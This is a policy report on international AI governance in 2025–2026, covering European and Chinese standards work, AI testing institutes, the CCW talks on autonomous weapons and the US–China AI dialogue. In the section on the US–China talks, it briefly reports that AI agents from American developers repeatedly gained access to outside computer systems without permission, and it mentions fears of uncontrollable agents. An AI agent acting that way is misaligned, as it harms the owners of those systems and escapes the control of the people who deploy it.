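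In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards. If the enquiry vote on a draft was positive, they would skip the final vote and deal with comments in the next edition. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this "an exceptional and temporary measure". A smaller group would finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus. EN 18286 may not have needed the shortcut, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June.

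This system gives private organisations considerable influence over what a public law means in practice. The European consumer body ANEC helped write EN 18286, so industry did not draft it alone. But European Ombudsman records show that a complainant pressed the Commission in January 2025 about CEN and CENELEC's transparency rules and the range of experts in JTC 21.

The EU could have relied on the existing ISO/IEC 42001 but chose a new text, which Smith calls a "home-grown" European standard in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Companies that already use the ISO standard can reuse some of their work, because BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) describes a mapping between the Act's obligations and their existing systems. Foreign governments can influence ISO texts through their national members, but American and Chinese members have no vote in CEN or CENELEC. The EU therefore keeps control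 of the details on which its own law depends.

EN 18286 supports the postponed high-risk rules rather than the duties for general-purpose models, so it has little to do with the frontier risks discussed at Bletchley.

### Does China dominate?

The Carnegie Endowment observed in 2023 that most policymakers would ignore technical standards if China's presence in standards bodies had not grown. China participated in 465 ISO committees and subcommittees in 2005 and 668 by the early 2020s. Standards also matter commercially, because a company whose patented technology becomes the standard gets a head start and can collect royalties.

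In 2024 China's industry ministry set a target of at least 50 national and sector AI standards by 2026, and participation in at least 20 international ones. *Strategic technology competition revisited* gives a strategic reason for such targets, arguing that great powers need to spread their technology abroad, that standards are a key channel for this, and that new fields such as AI give latecomers a better chance because the rules are not yet settled.

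China's results in SC 42 are modest compared with these ambitions. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), from an EU-funded project that follows Chinese standards, counts more than 100 Chinese experts among the committee's 800-plus. They have led 6 published standards and are leading 5 more. By its own count, SC 42 had published 40 standards and had 61 in progress in September 2025, so China's share is roughly 15% of the published standards and 8% of those in progress.

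China also holds few of the senior posts. SC 42's business plan lists 19 officers, including four from the United States, four from Ireland, three from Japan, two from the United Kingdom and one from China. The Americans include the committee manager and the chair, Wael William Diab, whose term runs until the end of 2027 according to ISO. SESEC credits China with leading two working groups, on data and on computing methods. The business plan lists an American as head of the data group, so either China took over the post in late 2025 or SESEC is mistaken. Even if China leads both groups, it would not have more posts than the United States.

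China's domestic use of international standards is also mixed. Its national committee had adopted two SC 42 texts by July 2025, on terminology and on AI management systems, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2025). In other cases China has written its own standards. It leads SC 42's project on the risks of generative AI, and experts from China's Alibaba Cloud are helping to write both that text and a Chinese standard on the same subject. They plan to borrow the international framework but change the technical content so much that the Chinese standard will not count as an adoption. Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the Chinese standard before the ISO version, partly to gain a first-mover advantage.

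China, like the EU, therefore helps write international standards but keeps its own version where domestic regulation is at stake. Chinese standards can also support law. In December 2025 China published three standards for large models, including one on testing, to support its rules on generative AI. Siemens was the only foreign company that helped develop the first two of these.

The United States leaves more of the work to companies. Its government has not set a target for the number of standards and has said it wants industry to lead. American influence in SC 42 shows that this approach can work, but it depends on companies sending people to meetings. Arnaud Taddei of the American chip company Broadcom, who chairs the ITU's cybersecurity group, complained in July 2026 that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. He said of his "friends in China" that they "have planned it,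 they have organized themselves".

### China's evaluation initiative at the ITU

The evidence for Chinese leadership is stronger at the ITU. In March 2025 the ITU adopted F.748.44, which its backers call the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, large models that developers use to build other products. It covers functionality, accuracy, reliability, security, interactivity and usefulness in real applications, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*. It also specifies reproducible tests and tools that do not favour a particular model.

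The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is leading work to turn this standard into a working test system. At the ITU's summit in Geneva in July 2026, it launched the International Initiative on Co-building Foundation Model Evaluation Ecosystems. Tanner and colleagues report that it called on organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation skills and benchmarking resources. The ITU also started a Chinese-led group on embodied AI, meaning robots and other physical systems.

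The initiative helps explain why China did not join the testing texts at Bletchley and Seoul. At the ITU, China is promoting international testing that a Chinese institution helps run, so its earlier objection was probably to who organised the testing.

However, the tests differ. F.748.44 mainly measures whether a model works well and resists attack. CADE's summary does not mention tests for help with biological weapons or for loss of control, which were central at Bletchley. As Tanner and colleagues describe it, the initiative also does not require any developer to submit a model, so a country can lead work on benchmarks without exposing its own companies to outside inspection.

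Other countries are also active at the ITU. The coalition behind another new group, on verifying the identity of AI agents, includes Huawei and China Mobile as well as the French company Thales and the French and South Korean governments. China is probably the best-organised participant in the ITU's AI work. That gives it influence over which subjects the ITU takes up, but there is little evidence yet that developers outside China test their models as the standard recommends.

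### The network of testing institutes

On 21 November 2024, the governments that had founded AI safety institutes after Bletchley launched their own forum for testing, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco. Its members were the institutes or equivalent offices of Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All but Kenya had belonged to the inner group at Bletchley and Seoul.

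China was not a founding member of the network, which grew out of a statement that leaders released at Seoul on the day China did not attend. No public evidence shows that the founders invited China or that China asked to join, so it is more accurate to call China a non-member than to say it refused to join.

China also lacks a single obvious counterpart. The safety association founded with government support in 2025 takes part in discussions abroad, CAICT works on evaluation, and another state institute, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, runs the committee that writes national AI standards. A foreign institute wanting to compare test results would have to work out which of the three could speak for the government.

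Members of the network have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same models, first in different languages and later as agents. They mainly wanted to learn whether their methods gave comparable results. In the language tests, safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, which matters to countries that would otherwise rely on English-language results from American developers.

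In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the coordinator, and UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) still lists the United States among the ten members. (Brookings wrote in March 2026 that the American centre still convened the network, but by then Britain had taken over its coordination.)

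The new name dropped "safety", as Britain and the United States had already done with their own institutes. This probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay, though no member has said so. The members have kept working on methods. They later met in Seoul and published a document on best practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

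### The American institute after its conversion

The Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, but the number of testing agreements with developers has grown. CAISI announced three in May 2026, adding to the two from 2024 with Anthropic and OpenAI.

The title of NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* indicates that the government now wants these tests to address national security. The new agreements let CAISI examine models before and after release and carry out related research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). They build on earlier partnerships that CAISI and the developers renegotiated to fit the commerce secretary's directives.

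The agreements cover only companies that consent, and Meta is not among the five that have. CAISI's place in the government is also uncertain. The June 2026 executive order on early access to frontier models puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge, and gives NIST, which houses CAISI, only a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether the order's access scheme will connect to CAISI's tests or run separately. If it runs separately, the government could obtain models early without using the office that has the most agreements to test them.

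CAISI also works on standards for AI agents. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three aims: industry-led standards with American leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. China has a competing plan. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration and other parties proposed Global Cooperation Initiative* reports that China's internet regulator and other parties proposed an international initiative on trust and interoperability between agents on 17 July 2026. Chinese committees were already writing nine technical documents on agents, including rules for how agents identify and find each other. Committee experts said China might later make them mandatory.

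AI agents need common rules more than most AI products do. When a manufacturer's agent orders parts from a supplier's agent, each has to establish whom the other represents and what it may agree to. If the two use different identity systems, the order fails or somebody has to bypass the check. Experts convened by Tanner and colleagues thought that the United States and China might adopt different standards for agents. That would raise costs for companies that trade with both countries, so those companies have a reason to press for compatibility.

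### Why cooperation on measurement is easier

The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI but belongs to a network of ten testing institutes and seeks leadership in standards bodies. These positions are compatible because governments can agree on a test without agreeing on what to do with the result. US officials can use a method developed with Britain and still decide alone whether a model is too dangerous to release.

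A developer also saves money if several governments accept the same test, and institutes can learn from each other's mistakes. American officials want to know whether a model could help attackers, whatever they think of the UN. Standards also suit a government that wants companies to lead, because company engineers write much of the text. China has similar reasons to take part in SC 42 and the ITU, where it can promote its technology without accepting foreign supervision of its laboratories.

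Cooperation becomes harder when governments have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Neither the standards bodies nor the testing network has produced the thresholds for severe risk that ministers hoped for at Seoul. Setting a threshold would mean agreeing that some models should stay off the market, and the few countries whose companies build those models would bear the losses.

Agreed test methods also do not guarantee access to a model or control over its release. British and American testers could agree on how to measure whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, run the test separately and get the same result, but Britain still could not make an American company withhold the model from the rest of the world. With a Chinese model, the network's members would have no agreed way even to request access before release, and the China Academy of Information and Communications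 Technology (CAICT) is not part of the group that writes their methods.

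## Autonomous weapons talks under a consensus rule

Most agreements on AI safety, including the Council of Europe treaty and the UN's Global Dialogue, leave out military uses. Governments have held separate talks for more than a decade on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated them. In November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on these weapons by 2028, but did not agree on whether it would be legally binding.

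### The convention and its expert group

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) dates from the early 1980s. It restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and the United Kingdom. The detailed rules are in separate protocols, each covering one kind of weapon. A ban on autonomous weapons would be a new protocol, like those on incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*.

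A group of governmental experts has led the talks on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS) since 2017. The group has agreed that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2026). Support has also grown for a "two-tier" approach, under which states would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law and restrict all others.

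Agreement on new rules has been much harder. Before the CCW's Review Conference of December 2021, many countries wanted a ban, but the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel were among those opposed, according to *The world just blew a ‘historic opportunity’ to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021). Russia and other opponents stopped the expert group from submitting a report on its work that year.

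In 2023 the parties gave the group three more years to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether the instrument would be binding. A government that opposed a treaty could therefore help draft the elements without conceding that there should be a treaty.

The consensus rule also affects how the group drafts. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised between meetings. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a government can accept a paragraph in March and reopen it in September, after others have made concessions in return. Any state can still block the whole report on the last evening, which gives the chair a strong reason to cut whatever is still disputed.

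States can also join a consensus while denying that the text changes anything. On the final day of the group's last session, in September 2026, Turkey said it was ready to accept the report on the understanding that the word "must" only restated duties each state already had. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Such reservations make agreement possible, but they also allow 128 governments to adopt the same sentence with different views of what it requires.

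### What six governments would accept

**The United States** has favoured rules that restate existing law. In a 2025 statement, it called the expert group the best forum for work on lethal autonomous weapons systems and asked other countries to endorse its Draft Articles. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, the draft bases its prohibitions and other measures on humanitarian law. Its eleven sponsors include the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. In the expert group, the United States also argued that human control and judgment help armed forces comply with the law but are not themselves legal requirements.

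American policy at home is stricter on this point. A Pentagon directive of January 2023 requires appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but the president can change it alone. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, and the Pentagon had not released the new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. A treaty duty on human judgment would have limited how the Pentagon could revise the directive. This may partly explain why, in Geneva, the United States resists a principle that its own armed forces already follow.

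**United Kingdom.** Britain also sponsors the Draft Articles, but it has argued for a fairly broad definition of the weapon. It said in 2025 that "selecting" a target already includes identifying it, so the definition need not list identification separately. Britain objects to the legal form of the rules. Two EU diplomats told Politico that it was among the countries that resisted binding rules at the November conference.

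Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and opposes a binding instrument. It also wants to keep the word "lethal" in the definition, as do China, Israel and the United States.

China's position is harder to establish. In 2018 it called for a protocol banning the use, but not the development, of fully autonomous lethal weapons. A 2022 Chinese working paper divided autonomous weapons into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones and described the unacceptable kind very narrowly. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher, called China's position "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

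**India.** India wants the definition to cover only weapons that can identify, select and attack a target, all without human intervention. Supporters of this view say a looser definition could include ordinary guided missiles. India has also questioned whether the chair's compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", would apply during design as well as use. In 2021, India, Russia and the United States were among the countries that doubted the need for a treaty, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021).

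Israel shares India's reservations about the phrase. It was initially willing to consider a compromise on "lethal", specifying that weapons with non-lethal effects are not excluded. But the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that at the November conference, Israel joined Russia and the United States in calling the demands for a protocol premature and excessive.

None of the six states has committed to a treaty that would stop it from building a weapon it is known to want. Several could accept a ban in principle, depending on how it defined the weapon.

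### How a definition can exempt a weapon

Suppose an army buys a drone that circles over a battlefield for an hour, compares what its camera sees with stored images of tanks, and dives on the first match. Nobody approves the strike, but an operator can call the drone back by radio. Most people would probably call this an autonomous weapon. Whether a ban would apply to it depends on the test:

| Test | Does it cover the drone? |
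|---|---|
| Capable of identifying, selecting and attacking a target without human intervention (the expert group's working description) | Yes |
| Designed mainly for autonomous attack (proposals the group did not adopt) | No, if the maker can show that it is mainly a surveillance drone |
| Lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond human expectations (China's "unacceptable" weapons, 2022) | No, because an operator can recall it |
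| Impossible to use in compliance with humanitarian law (the banned tier of the two-tier approach) | Probably not, because an army could use it lawfully against tanks in an empty desert |

On the usual reading of the Chinese paper, a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable. No army would want a weapon that it could not switch off and that hit targets at random. China, like any other military power, could support a ban on such weapons and keep building the drone.

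A milder form of the same criticism applies to the two-tier approach. The ban would not cover the drone, but restrictions would still apply, perhaps on where an army could use it and for how long. Most of the approach's practical effect would come from these restrictions, which are also the part states disagree about most.

Small changes in wording can also affect which weapons a definition covers. If a separate aircraft identified all the vehicles in a valley and the drone only chose one and attacked it, India's three-part definition might not cover the drone. If the target were an unmanned radar station, a state could argue that the drone was not "lethal" on that mission.

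On the last day, In den Bosch explained how he understood the group's working description. He said it depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or primary function. He also said that an apparent exemption for a "specific group of targets" can apply when officers choose a particular formation themselves, but not when they name only a category, such as tanks, and leave the drone to decide which objects to attack. This relatively strict approach closed the easiest loophole. But the description is provisional, and the exemption could become important if an army treated every vehicle in a large area as one formation.

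### The safeguards cut in September 2026

The expert group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026. The text affirmed that human control and judgment are necessary for compliance with international law, and it included restrictions on systems that cannot comply. It was still much weaker than the draft that delegates had started the week with. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version dropped:

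- references to the design and development of the weapons;
- all international law other than humanitarian law, which left out human rights law;
- ethical considerations;
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

Explainability and traceability would help investigators find out why a system attacked a particular target and who was responsible. Without a reference to design, a state could argue that its duties begin only when soldiers use the weapon. By then, its engineers have already made many of the decisions that determine how the weapon behaves.

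Three weeks later, The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had also removed a provision requiring humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The Post relied on documents it had seen and on three people familiar with the closed talks. American and Russian officials did not respond to its questions.

The Post's report is credible but not independently confirmed. Human Rights Watch's account supports most of it, including the roles of the two governments and the removal of references to ethics, predictability and reliability, but does not list human review of targets among the deletions. Other outlets that mention that deletion, including IANS and 1news.az's *UN conference fails to agree on ban on "killer robots"*, were repeating the Post, so their reports are not additional evidence.

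Reports also differ on the details. Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* says that the provision covered only "certain" targets, which would make its deletion a smaller change. The headline of Kommersant's *WP* says that the two countries removed a requirement for human control over military AI, but the final report still says that such control is necessary. The safest conclusion is that Russia and the United States weakened the text substantially, probably by removing a specific duty to check targets while leaving a general statement about human control.

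The specific duty to review targets chosen by AI would have mattered for systems that armies already use. The Post had reported that the US military used a chatbot made by Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. A chatbot that suggests targets to officers is not an autonomous weapon under the expert group's description, because people still decide whether to attack. The duty could have required those officers to check each suggestion properly, while a general reference to human judgment gives them much more freedom.

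### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. These votes show the positions governments take when they cannot block a decision.

| | December 2023 | December 2024 | December 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For–against–abstaining | 152–4–11 | 166–3–15 | 164–6–7 | 163–5–9 |
| United States | For | For | Against | Against |
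| Russia | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| China | Abstained | Did not oppose | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | Against | Did not oppose | For or absent | Did not oppose |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | Against | Against |
| United Kingdom | For | Did not oppose | For or absent | Did not oppose |

("Did not oppose" means that the state is not among the named opponents and could have voted for, abstained or stayed away. The October 2026 vote probably took place in the Assembly's disarmament committee, so its totals may differ from those of the full Assembly.)

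The United States changed its position most. It supported the 2024 resolution, which arranged two days of consultations in New York, but opposed the 2025 one, which created no new meetings and mainly called on CCW parties to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations". Bruun and colleagues attribute the American and Israeli changes partly to the new administration in Washington, and also to geopolitical tension and objections to the text. The new administration is the most convincing explanation for the American vote, since the resolution called for little that the previous administration had not already accepted.

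India moved the other way and has not voted against a resolution since 2023. China has never voted against one. Britain's voting record looks more supportive than its behaviour in Geneva, perhaps because a vote in New York commits it to very little, while its agreement in Geneva could eventually lead to a treaty.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the expert group's report. The CCW holds a Review Conference only every five years, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026.

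Support for negotiations had been growing. In September 2025, 42 parties said they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the rolling text. A year later, 76 countries supported negotiations, including 70 parties to the CCW, more than half of its members. By the end of the November conference the total was nearly 100, according to the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. That figure may be higher partly because of looser counting, but under majority voting either of the later totals would probably have been enough.

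Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the main proposal, which was to negotiate a protocol within a year. Human Rights Watch and other campaign groups had asked for the same timetable in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). None of the seven countries is a leading producer of AI, so they were asking others to give up the most, although some of the seven might have wanted such weapons later.

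Russia delayed the conference before delegates could discuss the proposal. On the first morning it objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, which prevented the parties from adopting an agenda. It accused the EU of politicising the talks, according to The Insider, a Russian news site citing the Guardian. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine. After six hours the conference president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, had not found a solution. Delegates continued in informal meetings, which did not require an agreed agenda.

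The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reports by Politico and NPR. Politico's diplomatic sources named the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel as American allies that also disliked the proposal for a binding protocol. The Guardian's list of countries that wanted only a political document also included France and Germany, but Politico reported that France suggested a "hybrid" text with binding and non-binding parts, and that Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. The two governments were probably looking for a compromise that the opponents could accept.

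A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The expert group will "elaborate" an instrument under humanitarian law and report back in 2028. The decision does not specify whether the instrument will be legally binding.

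ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that disappointed campaigners called the mandate "watered-down". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

Nakamitsu's optimism has some basis. The expert group previously had to formulate "elements", and it now has to "elaborate" an instrument, which is closer to drafting a complete text. UN members also used the verb "elaborate" in 2019 when they set up the committee that wrote the UN cybercrime convention. The deadline is also three years earlier than the American proposal would have allowed. But opponents of a treaty kept the consensus rule, which they needed most, so each of them can object again in 2028.

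The outcome shows more about Russia's position than about those of the other producers. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting* argues that Russia has used its veto enthusiastically while others have "quietly welcomed the cover". Because Russia blocked formal negotiations, China did not need to say whether it would have joined them, and Britain did not have to choose between its American ally and the majority. The United States openly opposed the proposal, but nobody knows whether it would have blocked an agreement alone.

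### The voluntary route

Governments have also tried to influence military AI through voluntary declarations, which no single country can block. The United States led one such effort, publishing the final version of its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023. The declaration asks states to use military AI in line with international law, test their systems, have senior officials oversee the most important ones, and be able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. By the end of 2024, more than 50 states had endorsed it, including the United Kingdom and Israel, but Russia, China and India had not.

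The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit produced a non-binding text:

| REAIM summit | Governments endorsing | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No | Yes |

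Participation by the largest producers therefore fell. Russia endorsed none of the texts. The United States endorsed the first two under President Biden but did not endorse the 2026 text, which matches the change in its General Assembly votes. China's government, by contrast, did not change between The Hague and Seoul. The Seoul text was somewhat more specific and said that humans should keep control over decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. This may have made it less attractive to China, which gave no detailed public explanation.

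The Netherlands and South Korea have also taken military AI to the UN General Assembly, which voted 167 to 5 in December 2025 to hold three days of informal exchanges on it in Geneva. The United States, Russia, Israel, Burundi and North Korea voted against. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. The American vote fits the Trump administration's wider objection to giving the UN a role in governing AI. Resistance to binding law does not easily explain it, because the resolution only arranged a discussion.

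Declarations can still be useful. An officer who wants more testing of a targeting system can cite a text that his government has endorsed, and allies can compare their procedures. But declarations cannot replace rules that apply to every army. Some governments also told the UN in 2025 that initiatives outside it could fragment the rules and undermine more inclusive efforts.

### Leaving the convention

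States that want a treaty can negotiate it outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines failed to get one in the CCW and concluded their own treaty in 1997. Another group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Campaigners have suggested this route for autonomous weapons since at least 2021, when Amnesty International UK called for committed states to lead an "external process". The General Assembly is another option, since it decides by majority vote and could also discuss police use of such weapons, which the CCW talks hardly address.

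The main argument for leaving the CCW is that opponents can block progress there indefinitely. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could have a clear definition and real prohibitions. It would bind the countries that joined and might make autonomous weapons less acceptable in others. Supporters could start with the expert group's report, since Russia and the United States have already joined the consensus on it, and restore the safeguards that those two countries removed.

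The landmine treaty also shows the main weakness of this plan. Most countries joined it, including the United Kingdom, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined either it or the cluster munitions convention. The stigma against landmines discouraged their use for many years, even by some countries outside the treaty, but it weakened when members began to fear war. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

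Autonomous weapons would be harder to regulate by treaty than landmines. Most armies could fight without landmines, but many now consider autonomy central to future warfare. Compliance would also be harder to check, because inspectors can find and count landmines, whereas a drone may switch from human control to autonomous attack after a software update. The treaty would probably have fewer wealthy members than the landmine treaty, since Britain, Japan and South Korea all resisted binding rules in November. Members could refuse to sell components to countries outside the treaty, but the states that most want it do not control many of the important components.

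According to Bruun and colleagues, most governments in 2025 still regarded the CCW as the most suitable forum for now. Its members include the main military powers, but their membership achieves little if they never accept a rule, and Russia, the United States and China have each avoided endorsing negotiations. Negotiating a treaty outside the CCW would produce law sooner, but that law would probably not bind the countries that build the most advanced weapons.

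The majority could combine the two routes by using the next two years to write a strong text in the expert group and threatening to adopt it elsewhere if the 2028 report makes no progress. The threat would most influence countries such as Britain and Germany, which would find it awkward to stay outside a treaty that most of their European partners had joined. Russia would have little reason to care, since it has accepted being outvoted in the General Assembly every year since 2023.

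## Direct talks between the United States and China

On 19 November 2026, while diplomats in Geneva were arguing over autonomous weapons, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. It was their third meeting of the year, and after the second, in September, the two governments had announced a regular dialogue on AI and an incident channel. Direct talks exclude every other state, but they allow the two largest AI producers to reach agreements without having to persuade anyone else.

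### Geneva and Lima, 2024

At a summit in California in November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI. Their officials met only once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and never set a date for a second meeting.

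Biden and Xi got slightly further when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, so only China's agreement was new. Two months before the Lima meeting, China had declined to endorse the Seoul text on military AI, which contained the same idea. Since China accepted the idea in Lima, it probably hadn't been objecting to human control of nuclear weapons itself.

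The Lima statement was a political commitment that did not define "control" or provide a way to verify compliance. An AI system could mistakenly report a missile launch and leave a president four minutes to respond. The president would still make the decision, as the statement requires, but would base it on the system's mistake.

### The gap and the restart

Trump took office two months after the Lima meeting, and the governments held no further official AI talks for well over a year. Xi raised the subject when he met Trump in South Korea on 30 October 2025. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) reports that Xi listed AI, telecom fraud and infectious diseases among the areas for cooperation. It was unclear how the White House responded.

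The talks resumed after Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry then confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, described the summit's main result as "a mutually useful ambiguity". Both governments claimed that the relationship was now more stable because of their efforts, but Washington emphasised practical deals, while Beijing emphasised a general doctrine of "strategic stability". The later agreement on AI was similarly ambiguous.

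Officials first discussed AI at trade talks in New York on Sunday 20 September. According to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, led the American one. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the countries' trade consultation mechanism. The earlier Geneva meeting, in 2024, took place outside that mechanism.

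Discussing AI in trade talks brought it to the attention of senior officials who met often and reported to their presidents. It also tied the subject to a fragile tariff truce and put economic officials in charge of a discussion that will soon need engineers if the governments want to agree on tests or incident reports.

### Why the two governments started talking

Over the summer of 2026, AI agents from American developers repeatedly gained access to outside computer systems without permission. Such an agent could plausibly break into a Chinese network, or a Chinese agent into an American one, without either government intending an attack.

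Both governments also worry about how others use AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, Bessent said the talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. These are easier subjects for rivals than most, because a criminal group that can shut down a port, for example, threatens both countries, and neither gains an advantage over the other by tolerating it.

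Some Chinese commentators argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining an advantage, especially after many countries joined China's new AI organisation in July, according to Asia Times (2026). But Trump and Xi had already agreed on a dialogue in May, so the organisation can't have been the original reason for the talks, though it might have made Washington more eager.

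The third influence came from the companies. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk) publicly supported stricter regulation of frontier AI or a slower pace of development. Amodei argued that this would require cooperation with China, though he also wanted to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power. Both governments initially rejected the idea, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and each suspected a trick by the other side:

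- Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Before meeting Xi in September, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", as DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reported.
- China's leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States.

These replies make sense if both governments think mainly about relative gains. Whichever country slowed down first would risk falling behind unless it could confirm that the other had slowed too, and neither government proposed a way to check. An incident channel doesn't raise this problem, since warning a rival about an accident leaves both countries' models as capable as before. This is probably why the governments could agree on a channel in the same month they dismissed a slowdown.

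The two leaders have differed more in their public language than in their positions. At the White House, Xi told Trump that the two leading AI nations had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control, while Trump mainly stressed the American lead. But Xi did not propose a limit on development either, and ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead* reports that both leaders resisted calls to slow down. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he added that "we have to watch it".

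Industry warnings continued on 22 November, when Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay on the danger of losing control of much more capable systems. Neither government appears to have changed its position in response.

### The September texts

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on the final evening, and China's State Council published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com quotes the relevant passages from both:

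| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The texts are otherwise almost identical, which suggests that officials negotiated them together. Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, so they evidently counted the New York talks as part of the dialogue. Some press reports, however, called the November round the first.

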